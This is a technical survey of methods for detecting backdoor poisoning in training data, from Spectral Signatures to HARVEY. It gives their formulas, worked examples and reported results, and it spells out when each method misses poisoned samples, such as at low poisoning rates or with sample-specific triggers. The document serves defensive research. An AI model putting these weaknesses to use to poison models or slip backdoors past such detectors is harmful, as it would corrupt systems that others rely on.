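Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training pushes the activations of clean and backdoor samples apart. The trigger alone is enough to predict the label in a poisoned training set, so training strengthens the network's response to it. They compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with 500 backdoor samples that had the same label. The two groups were hard to tell apart by their pixels but clearly separated by their activations at a late layer of the network.

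Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) give a different explanation in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A truck with a patch still looks like a truck, and the network still has to tell ordinary trucks from birds, so the patched truck's activations should keep some truck features. The network doesn't need to separate one kind of bird from another.

To test this, they merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added backdoor samples made from 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations of the backdoor samples lay close to those of real 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations of the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another.

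Both explanations may be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. When Tang and colleagues put one trigger on traffic signs from two classes, the activations for the two sets of triggered images partly merged and stayed apart from those for clean images of the target class. This fits the first explanation, that the trigger dominates. That explanation is weaker for source-specific backdoors, because the trigger alone does not decide the label. The second explanation does not apply to clean-label poisoning, where the backdoor samples come from the target class.

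### Spectral Signatures: the direction of greatest variance

If a small group of samples lies far from the rest, the class as a whole is more spread out along the line between the two groups. Tran and colleagues use this in a method called Spectral Signatures, which cleans a training set as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the activations r_i of every sample at one layer, and subtract the class average r̄.
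3. Find the top singular vector v, which is the direction along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Give each sample the score τ_i = ((r_i − r̄)·v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores from each class. The number removed is 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of backdoor samples.
6. Train a new network on what remains.

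The method needs no clean data, but the defender has to guess how many backdoor samples there are. It also removes samples from every class, whether or not the class contains a trigger. If the defender assumes 500 backdoor samples on CIFAR-10, the method discards 750 images from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. The method would discard the same number from a dataset with no backdoor.

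**The separation condition.** Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the share of backdoor samples within the class, which must be below one half, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and backdoor samples. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If this condition holds, some threshold on the score separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction ε of the backdoor samples below it. The required distance grows as the poisoning rate falls, and reducing ε from 10% to 1% makes it about 3.2 times as large.

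Tran and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with small triggers, such as a single coloured pixel or an X, in eight combinations of source class, target class and trigger. They tested each combination twice, once with backdoor samples equal to 5% of the target class (250 images) and once with 10% (500 images). Their method removed every backdoor sample in nine of the 16 runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the network classified triggered images as the target class at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did.

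Tran and colleagues also tested the method on a more varied class, which they made by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and poisoned with automobiles. The method removed every backdoor sample in all eight runs.

The reported results for the spectral signature method come from the layer where it removed the most backdoor samples on average. A real defender cannot choose the layer this way, because that requires knowing which samples are poisoned, but the method also worked at many other late layers. Researchers have since applied it outside image classification, for example to models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

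### A worked example

The method fails when the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the trigger. This can happen at low poisoning rates even if the backdoor samples are far from the clean ones.

Tran and colleagues' proof contains a formula for the covariance of the mixed class, which describes its variance in every direction:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the clean and backdoor samples, and Δ is the difference between their averages. The last term is the extra variance that comes from having two groups.

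Suppose the clean samples in a class have a variance of 4 in the direction where they vary most and a variance of 1 in another direction. The backdoor samples have the same variances but are shifted by 8 along that other direction.

| | 10% of the class poisoned | 1% of the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added by the shift, ε(1 − ε) × 8² | 5.76 | 0.63 |
| Total variance along the trigger's direction | 6.76 | 1.63 |
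| Largest clean variance | 4 | 4 |
| Direction that Spectral Signatures uses | the trigger's | the other one |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method finds the right direction, and the average score is about 53 for backdoor samples and 1.6 for clean ones. At 1%, it scores samples along a direction in which the two groups look the same, so it does no better than guessing. The shift is still 8 standard deviations and would be obvious along the right direction. The method switches between these directions at a poisoning rate of about 4.9%, where the two variances are equal.

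The example also shows that the separation condition is stricter than necessary. With σ² = 4 and ε = 10%, it requires a distance of about 15.5, but a distance of 8 is enough here.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the signal from real triggers often lies in low-variance directions. They put a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 trucks and labelled them "deer". With 500 backdoor samples, Spectral Signatures reduced the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the method discarded clean images and so increased the share of backdoor samples.

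### Activation Clustering: splitting each class in two

Activation Clustering, a method by Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, looks for the two groups directly. It takes the last hidden layer's activations and sorts the training samples by the label the network gives them. Because distances between samples are less informative in thousands of dimensions, it reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.

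The method then splits each class into two clusters with an algorithm called 2-means. The algorithm assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats. It always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three:

- **Relative size.** A clean class should split roughly in half, while a poisoned class should split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
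- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to samples in the same cluster and b is the average distance to samples in the other. A high average suggests two real groups.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. If the new network mostly gives the samples a different label, they are probably backdoor samples.

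When 10% of the handwritten digits in each class were backdoor samples, clustering the model's activations put 99.97% of samples in the correct group, backdoor or clean. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way put only 58.6% in the correct group. Clustering activations made no errors on American traffic signs or on movie reviews where the backdoor trigger was a fixed signature at the end.

Deciding which classes were poisoned was harder. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. One clean class of digits split 30% to 70%, while a poisoned class of warning signs split 29% to 71%, so the size test was hardly useful for distinguishing them. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones. A threshold of 0.12 would have flagged eight of the ten poisoned classes and no clean ones.

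Exclusionary reclassification separated all ten pairs. Its score is the number of samples that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. The score was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. But the defender has to train another network, and the test would probably miss clean-label poisoning, since those samples belong to the class they are labeled as.

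Activation Clustering forms its clusters without clean data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest using a clean set, if one is available, to estimate the silhouette score of a clean class. Otherwise, they recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on their own experiments on labelled data.

**Low poisoning rates.** All these tests used poisoning rates of at least about 9% within the class. The worked example shows why lower rates are a problem. 2-means looks for the split that most reduces the spread within clusters. At a poisoning rate of ε, separating the backdoor samples reduces the spread by ε(1 − ε) × 8², which is 5.76 at 10% and 0.63 at 1%. Cutting the clean samples in half along their widest direction reduces it by about 2.5, if they follow a normal distribution. The algorithm therefore isolates the backdoor samples at 10%, but at 1% it cuts the clean samples in half and leaves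 backdoor samples on both sides.

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) tested Activation Clustering on handwritten digits with a patch trigger. Its AUROC was 0.997 when 18.6% of the target class was poisoned, but 0.628 at 5%.

### SPECTRE: whitening before scoring

Hayase and colleagues' method, SPECTRE, whitens the activations, meaning it rescales them so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the worked example, this reduces the clean variance of 4 to 1 and leaves the trigger's direction unchanged. At a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger's direction then has the largest variance, 1.63, compared with 1 in every other direction.

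Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender does not know which samples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class instead would partly hide the trigger. At a 10% rate, the variance along the trigger's direction is 6.76, so whitening would divide the shift of 8 by √6.76, reducing it to about 3.1.

Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, an algorithm that estimates the mean and covariance of the clean majority even though some samples are corrupted. Ordinary estimates are fragile in this situation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The procedure for a class has four steps:

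1. Reduce the activations to their k main directions.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with the robust estimator.
3. Whiten every sample: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Score the whitened samples and remove those with the highest scores, again 1.5 times the assumed number of backdoor samples.

**Choosing the number of directions.** The first step is necessary because the robust estimator is guaranteed to be accurate only if the number of samples grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Each CIFAR-10 image had 4,096 activations, whose square is about 17 million, but each class has only 5,000 images. The guarantee also assumes that clean activations are normally distributed. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) shows a related problem with ordinary whitening, which strongly amplifies noise when there are nearly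 as many dimensions as samples.

No single value of k worked for every attack. One clean-label attack required a k of at most 55, while an attack with only 31 backdoor samples required at least 85. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, whitens all the data using the samples that remain, and computes the average score. It keeps the k with the highest average, since backdoor samples should stand out strongly if the removal succeeded.

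This choice of k removed 98.2% of backdoor samples on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average but only 4% in the worst case. SPECTRE uses the same quantity to find the target class, and it found the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

**The score.** There are two obvious ways to score a whitened sample. One is its squared distance from the centre, which counts all directions equally. The other is its squared distance along the top direction only, as in Spectral Signatures. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score, which it adapts from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*:

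τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1) )

Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The setting α controls how much high-variance directions count. At α = 0, all directions count equally, and as α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the direction of largest variance.

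Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the worked example at a 1% rate, this weights the trigger's direction e⁴, or about 55, times as heavily as any other direction. The compromise matters most when backdoor samples differ from clean ones in several directions. In one test with 250 backdoor samples and two trigger patterns, the squared distance missed 69 of them, the top direction alone missed 97, and the compromise missed 30.

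Dong, Hopkins and Li whitened their data with a separate clean dataset. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator instead, so it needs no clean samples.

In their main experiment, Hayase and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, applied each defence and trained a new network. The table gives the new network's attack success rate. The periodic trigger is a faint wave across the whole image. The three-pixel attack divides the backdoor samples among three patterns, so these samples do not all share one direction.

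| Trigger | Backdoor samples | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Periodic | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| Periodic | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% |

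SPECTRE also removed every backdoor sample in nine tests of clean-label attacks. In the three tests with only 62 backdoor samples, Spectral Signatures found none and clustering found between two and five.

The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. The quantum entropy score found 131 of 250 one-pixel backdoor samples without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening, and 249 with robust whitening.

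These results come from one dataset, and Hayase and colleagues gave every method the true number of backdoor samples. The clustering baseline is also weaker than it could be, because they specified which cluster to remove samples from, but the samples within it were chosen at random.

### SCAn: comparing a class with the others

Source-specific backdoors are hard to detect by examining one class at a time. When Tang and colleagues plotted the activations of a class targeted by such a backdoor along their two main directions, the backdoor and clean samples were mixed together. They designed SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) to detect these backdoors.

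SCAn treats the activations of a sample in class t as a sum of two parts:

r = μ_t + e

The first part, μ_t, is the identity of the class, which all its clean samples share. The second, e, is the variation between samples. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that the variation has the same distribution in every class, since different people smile in similar ways. A poisoned class contains two identities, one for its clean samples and one for its backdoor samples.

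The defender first estimates the covariance of the variation, S_e, from a clean set that covers many classes. SCAn then finds the best way to divide each class of the suspect data into two groups. It starts with a random division, computes the group averages μ₁ and μ₂, reassigns the samples along the direction S_e⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Like whitening, multiplying by S_e⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which clean samples vary little.

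Finally, SCAn measures how much better two groups describe the class than one:

J_t = Σ_r [ (r − μ_t)ᵀS_e⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS_e⁻¹(r − μ_j) ]

Here μ_j is the average of the group that contains the sample. Two groups always fit at least slightly better than one, so SCAn compares each class with the others. It flags a class whose J_t is far from the median, measured in units of the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median).

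In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each type of backdoor. The table shows the share of clean classes that each detector flagged when it caught 95% of the target classes.

| Dataset and backdoor | SCAn | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, source-specific | 0.15% | 77.5% |
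| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 0% | 21.1% |

The two methods work equally well on ordinary backdoors, but SCAn works far better on source-specific ones. These figures describe classes, so they do not show how many individual samples each method would catch.

SCAn needs a small amount of clean data. It still worked when the clean set was 0.3% the size of the whole dataset, and when up to 17% of the images in the clean set were backdoor samples. It needs more clean data when there are several backdoors with different target classes, because they change what a typical class looks like. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss some target classes when there were eight or more triggers.

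The method also needs enough backdoor samples to form a second group. Tang and colleagues estimate that when SCAn screens inputs one at a time, it must process about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, so an attacker could succeed dozens of times first.

### Beatrix: looking beyond the average

Spectral Signatures and SCAn depend on a difference between the average activations of clean and backdoor samples. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that this difference shrinks when each image has its own trigger. They also question the assumption behind SPECTRE and SCAn that activations follow a normal distribution. In their test on a model with sample-specific triggers, about 60% of the activations did not.

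Their detector, Beatrix, examines which activations occur together. A convolutional layer produces several channels, each of which is a grid of numbers that records where in the image some feature appears. If v is a table with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

Each entry multiplies two channels position by position and adds the results. Suppose there are two positions and two channels. If both channels have the values (1, 0), their entry is 1, because they are active in the same place. If one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), the entry is 0. Each channel averages 0.5 in both cases, so a detector that used only channel averages could not distinguish them.

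Beatrix also computes higher-order Gram matrices, G^p = (v^p (v^p)ᵀ)^(1/p), where v^p is v with every activation raised to the power p. These give more weight to strong activations. Ma and colleagues found that detection stopped improving after the fourth order.

For each class, the detector uses clean images to record the median and the median absolute deviation of every entry. It accepts values within ten deviations of the median. If the median is 5 and the deviation is 0.2, the accepted range is 3 to 7. A value of 10.5 exceeds the upper limit by 3.5, half of that limit, so it contributes 0.5. The input's score is the average contribution over all entries. Medians suit small clean sets because a few odd images hardly affect them.

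Beatrix uses a second test to determine whether a whole class is poisoned. The test compares the activations of the flagged samples with those of the rest, without assuming that either group is normally distributed.

In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues used an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, and gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoor samples or target classes that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

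| Task and trigger | Beatrix | SCAn | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding target classes, traffic signs, sample-specific | 91.1% | 36.9% | 11.1% | – |
| Finding target classes, traffic signs, fixed | 96.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | – |
| Screening inputs, CIFAR-10, sample-specific | 97.2% | 33.0% | – | 28.3% |
| Screening inputs, CIFAR-10, fixed | 97.2% | 93.5% | – | 91.7% |

Beatrix has a large advantage on sample-specific triggers and almost none on fixed ones. The traffic-sign test of sample-specific triggers used 43 models, one for each possible target class. Beatrix found 41 of the 43 target classes and wrongly flagged about six of the 1,806 clean classes.

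Beatrix needs clean data to set both its accepted ranges and its threshold. But Ma and colleagues could identify the target class with only eight clean images per class, or when five of the 30 supposedly clean images were backdoor samples. Both SCAn and Beatrix therefore tolerate a clean set that is about one sixth poisoned. A defender might be able to use a random part of a lightly poisoned dataset as the clean set, if the poisoning rate within the target class is low enough.

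### CCA-UD: letting the number of clusters vary

Activation Clustering and SCAn always divide a class into two groups. A clean class may have more than two natural groups, and several triggers may produce several groups of backdoor samples. Guo, Tondi and Barni designed CCA-UD (clustering and centroids analysis universal defence) to avoid fixing the number of groups in advance.

CCA-UD first reduces each sample's activations to two numbers with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together. It then groups the samples with DBSCAN, which defines clusters as dense regions. A sample is a core sample if at least 20 samples, including itself, lie within a set radius of it. Each cluster grows outward from one core sample to the next. Samples outside the radius of every core sample are outliers, which CCA-UD flags immediately. The number of clusters depends on the data, and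 a small cluster can remain separate from larger ones.

The next step tests what each cluster does to the model's predictions. CCA-UD takes the average activations of the cluster and subtracts the average of a few clean samples from the same class:

β = (average of the cluster) − (average of clean samples in the class)

If the cluster consists of backdoor samples labelled "bird", β should contain the features of the trigger. CCA-UD adds β to the activations of clean images from the other classes and runs the results through the rest of the network. If nearly all of these images are then classified as "bird", the cluster is poisoned. If the cluster consists of real birds in an unusual pose, β should be small and most of the images should keep their original classification. Unlike exclusionary reclassification, this test can also detect clean-label poisoning, because it does not require the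 poisoned samples to be mislabelled.

In their main experiment, Guo, Tondi and Barni varied the share of backdoor samples in the target class from 2.5% to 55%. The table gives AUROCs for handwritten digits with a patch trigger. A 2.5% share is about 150 images, or 0.26% of the whole training set.

| Share of the class poisoned | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.810 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
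| 5% | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

SCAn's score collapses at a 55% poisoning rate because SCAn treats the smaller group as poisoned, and at that rate the clean samples are the minority. Activation Clustering fails in the same way. CCA-UD does not depend on which group is larger.

The differences between the methods are small for this trigger at moderate poisoning rates but grow in harder cases. With a faint brightness gradient as the trigger and 3.5% of the class poisoned, the AUROC was 0.777 for Beatrix and 0.966 for CCA-UD. On pictures of clothing, where the layer had 9,216 activations, Beatrix averaged 0.519 and CCA-UD 0.997. Guo, Tondi and Barni think the products of activations that Beatrix uses become uninformative when a layer has so many activations.

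A detector with a high AUROC could still miss most backdoor samples. Each detector used a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of clean validation samples. For the gradient trigger at 3.5%, SCAn had an AUROC of 0.948 but detected only 22.2% of the backdoor samples at that threshold, while CCA-UD detected 87.1%. Activation Clustering had an AUROC of 0.999 when 35.9% of the class was poisoned, but it detected none of the backdoor samples because the smaller cluster was too large to count as suspicious.

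CCA-UD uses clean samples to compute β, to test β's effect on other classes and to set the threshold. Its clustering step, DBSCAN, needs no clean samples, but Guo, Tondi and Barni chose the radius and the minimum number of neighbours by comparing detection results on labelled data. They used the same settings for every dataset and network. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN in 2018 but preferred 2-means for its speed and accuracy. They tested higher poisoning rates, at which 2-means works well, and used a different technique to reduce the dimensionality of the activations, so their results do not necessarily conflict with those of Guo, Tondi and Barni.

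## Can a detector mix the two signals, or watch training instead?

Some methods fall between the two families. IBD-PSC changes a model's activations and then checks its output, while Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves either the model's output or its activations. Other methods examine how the model learned each training sample, without using either signal.

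### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model instead of the image

SCALE-UP's brightening runs into the upper limit on pixel values. A model's parameters have no such limit, so Hou, Feng and colleagues amplify those instead. Their method, *IBD-PSC*, works on batch normalisation layers, which put each activation a on a common scale and then adjust it with two learned parameters, γ and β:

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

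Here μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 multiplies the layer's output b by 1.5.

The defender makes five altered copies of the model. The first copy has its last k batch normalisation layers amplified, the next has its last k + 1, and so on up to k + 4. The score, parameter-oriented scaling consistency (PSC), is the average confidence of the five copies in the original label:

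PSC(x) = (1/5) Σ_i F_i(x)_y′, for i = k to k + 4

F_i is the copy with i amplified layers, and y′ is the label that the unaltered model gives to image x. Suppose the unaltered model labels a truck with a corner patch "bird", and the copies give that label probabilities of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The image's PSC is 0.98, above the threshold of 0.9, so the detector flags it. A clean truck whose probabilities for "truck" are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 has a PSC of 0.3 and passes.

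Amplification increases the feature norm, which is the overall size of the list of activations. Hou and colleagues argue that a large enough norm sends any image to the target class. They assume that the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, and they reason that the target class must have the widest one because it has to include triggered images of every kind. A point far from the centre of every class is then most likely to come from the target class.

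Suppose, for example, that a single activation has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 for frogs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for the target class, "bird". A value of 4 is about 15 times as likely to come from a frog as from a bird. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 6, which still suggests a frog. Multiplying by 1.5 again gives 9, which is about five times as likely to come from a bird. The scaling therefore changes the clean frog's label to "bird", while a triggered image that was already labeled "bird" keeps that label.

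But a clean image of a bird should keep its label too, so the theorem implies that the detector will flag clean images of the target class. In practice, whether it does depends on the attack. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
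|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 72.74% | 29.00% | 0.20% | 1.88% |
| Blended | 54.28% | 19.80% | 18.34% | 2.64% |
| WaNet | 76.70% | 28.11% | 69.20% | 8.16% |
| ISSBA | 93.93% | 20.70% | 17.22% | 0.61% |
| BATT (rotated image) | 57.74% | 18.78% | 0.87% | 6.90% |

For the patch, amplification pushes the model's confidence below the threshold even more reliably on real birds than on other clean images. Hou and colleagues call part of this behaviour unexpected and leave the explanation to future work. For WaNet, the detector would reject about seven in ten real birds.

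The theorem also does not specify how much amplification is enough. For one attack designed to evade detection, multiplying the first layer's parameters by 100,000 caused only 0.44% of clean images to be classified as the target class. Hou and colleagues therefore apply a small factor to many layers, which works better but is not covered by the theorem.

**Results.** The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

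| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blended | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Physical patch | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| BATT | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Average of the seven | 0.645 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

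IBD-PSC has the highest score on every attack, and its advantage is largest on the blended trigger, which brightening tends to erase. The paper lists an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP, but SCALE-UP's seven scores average 0.874, so IBD-PSC's improvement over it is smaller than the one calculated from the listed average.

Hou and colleagues also tested a source-specific backdoor. IBD-PSC scored 0.986 and TeCo 1.000, but SCALE-UP scored only 0.614. Guo and colleagues reported 0.971 for SCALE-UP on this type of attack. The two teams may have built the backdoor differently, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the higher figure.

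When the model has no backdoor, IBD-PSC flags 2% to 3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 6% to 7% on traffic signs and less than 0.4% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. This makes it much safer than TeCo to run on a model that may be harmless.

The defender needs access to the model's parameters and some clean, correctly labelled images (Hou and colleagues use 100). To choose which batch normalisation layers to amplify, the defender starts with one and adds one more at a time until the model misclassifies more than 60% of these images. When Hou and colleagues amplified every batch normalisation layer instead, the AUROC fell to 0.664 on the blended trigger and 0.224 on the label-consistent attack.

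Choosing layers for each model also helps against an attacker who prepares for amplification. Hou and colleagues trained backdoored models to classify clean images correctly even when the models were amplified. The procedure then set k to 15 instead of the usual 10, so it reached layers that this training had not covered. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.979 for the patch and BATT, but fell as low as 0.819 for WaNet, in a version of the attack that succeeded 81% of the time.

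The method also depends on batch normalisation, but transformers generally use a different kind of normalisation. Hou and colleagues tested the method on three types of convolutional network.

### Cognitive Distillation: the smallest sufficient part of an image

If a trigger determines the prediction, removing most of the rest of the image should not change it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) use this idea in Cognitive Distillation, a detector introduced in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. It searches for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output, and treats an unusually small part as a sign of a trigger.

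The search adjusts a mask m, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep). The masked image is

x_m = x ⊙ m + (1 − m) ⊙ δ

where δ is a random colour that fills the discarded areas. The colour changes at every step of the search. If the filling were always black, the search could not tell whether the model needed a black pixel or ignored it.

The best mask minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + βTV(m)

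The first term measures how much the model's output changes when the image is masked. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours small masks. TV(m), the total variation, measures differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks over scattered dots. The settings α and β control the balance between the terms. After 100 optimisation steps, the sum of the mask values is the image's score, and a low score suggests a backdoor sample.

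A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. The mask values might add up to 300 if the model needs most of a truck's outline to recognise it, but only 15 if a 3-by-3 patch is enough to produce "bird".

The same procedure can use either signal, because the output f(x) can be the model's raw class scores or the activations of its last convolutional layer. Class scores worked better in the experiments, with an average AUROC of 0.965 on training data, compared with 0.927 for activations.

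Huang and colleagues found small masks even for blended and warped triggers, which cover the whole image. They suggest that the model learns only the simplest part of the trigger that predicts the label.

They tested this by removing part of the trigger from the training data. For eight triggers that covered the whole image, they kept the trigger only where the mask value was above 0.05 and restored the clean pixels elsewhere. The reduced triggers covered about 40% of the image. Models trained on the reduced triggers still responded to the full ones, with little or no loss in attack success rate. For WaNet and two other attacks, the rate rose slightly.

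The table gives AUROCs for finding backdoor samples in CIFAR-10 training sets with a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over six types of network. Cognitive Distillation uses class scores here. STRIP's overlays came from the poisoned training set because the defender had no clean data. Huang and colleagues say this made little difference.

| Attack | Activation Clustering | STRIP | Cognitive Distillation |
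|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.776 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Blended | 0.762 | 0.846 | 0.935 |
| WaNet | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.957 |
| DFST | 0.805 | 0.581 | 0.890 |
| Nashville (photo filter) | 0.893 | 0.516 | 0.981 |
| Smooth (low-frequency pattern) | 0.821 | 0.585 | 0.911 |

STRIP is better than Cognitive Distillation on the simple patch, but STRIP's overlays disrupt triggers that change the style of the whole image. Cognitive Distillation detects these triggers much better. It also scores well above mask-aware SPC on DFST, although the networks and poisoning rates differ. Cognitive Distillation fits a new mask to each image instead of one mask to the whole dataset, so the location of the important pixels can vary from image to image.

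The method can therefore compute its score without clean data, but it has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every image, and it also needs a threshold. For a training set, Huang and colleagues suggest looking for scores far below the mean or median. For screening inputs, they assume a small clean set and place the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations below that set's mean score. They used one standard deviation in their experiments, which would flag about 16% of clean images if the scores followed a normal distribution.

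A small mask shows that the model relies on a small part of the image, which can happen without an attacker. Huang and colleagues applied the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Blond hair and heavy makeup were strongly overrepresented in the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for the gender classifier. Both are known shortcuts for predicting gender in this dataset.

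A defender who automatically removed images with small masks would discard harmless photographs, perhaps many from one group of people. Huang and colleagues recommend examining these images even in a clean dataset, because they may reveal a bias. They also report that attackers who knew about the method could only partly evade it, and had to accept a lower success rate or a more visible trigger.

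### Splitting a dataset by training loss

A defender who trains the model can also look at how easily it learns each sample. The loss on a sample measures how poorly the model predicts the sample's label. If the model gives the label a probability of p, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

Networks often learn backdoor samples faster than clean ones, because a trigger is a simpler pattern than, for example, the shape of a bird. Several defences therefore treat samples with a low loss early in training as suspicious. The loss threshold is hard to choose, since some clean images are also easy to learn.

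*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) compares several such defences that use no clean data. One of them, DBD, first trains without the labels, so that backdoor samples later have a high loss, and then splits the data in half. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a 10% blended attack, backdoor samples made up 11.6% of the half that DBD kept as clean, a higher share than in the original data.

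Zhao and Wressnegger propose the opposite approach. Learning the normal task well without learning the backdoor is hard, but learning the backdoor is easy. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that knows the backdoor and little else, then uses it to filter the data:

1. Train a model on all the data for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and take the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspects.
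2. Train a new model on the suspects, then make it unlearn the remaining samples by increasing their loss. Use this model to divide the whole dataset again, and take the half of the new suspects with the lowest loss for the next round. Repeat for 20 rounds.
3. Use the model from the first round to rescue clean samples from the final group of suspects.
4. Train the final model on everything outside the remaining group.

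The third step is necessary because the last model gives the target class such low loss that most real birds are flagged as suspects. The model from the first round still recognizes ordinary birds well enough to separate them from triggered images.

HARVEY divides the samples by reverse cross-entropy, which in this setting is C(1 − p), where C is a positive constant and p is the probability the model gives the sample's label. Zhao and Wressnegger report that this loss separates the groups better than ordinary cross-entropy. But both losses fall as p rises, so for a given model they put the samples in the same order. The practical advantage of reverse cross-entropy is its fixed range, which gives a natural threshold. HARVEY uses C/2, so it flags a sample as suspect if p is above one half.

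This also explains one of the paper's comparisons. With ordinary cross-entropy and a threshold of 5, the final model's accuracy on the WaNet dataset fell from 93.6% to 84.1%. The method kept only samples with a loss above 5, which means the backdoored model gave their labels a probability below 0.7%. A better threshold would probably have removed much of the difference.

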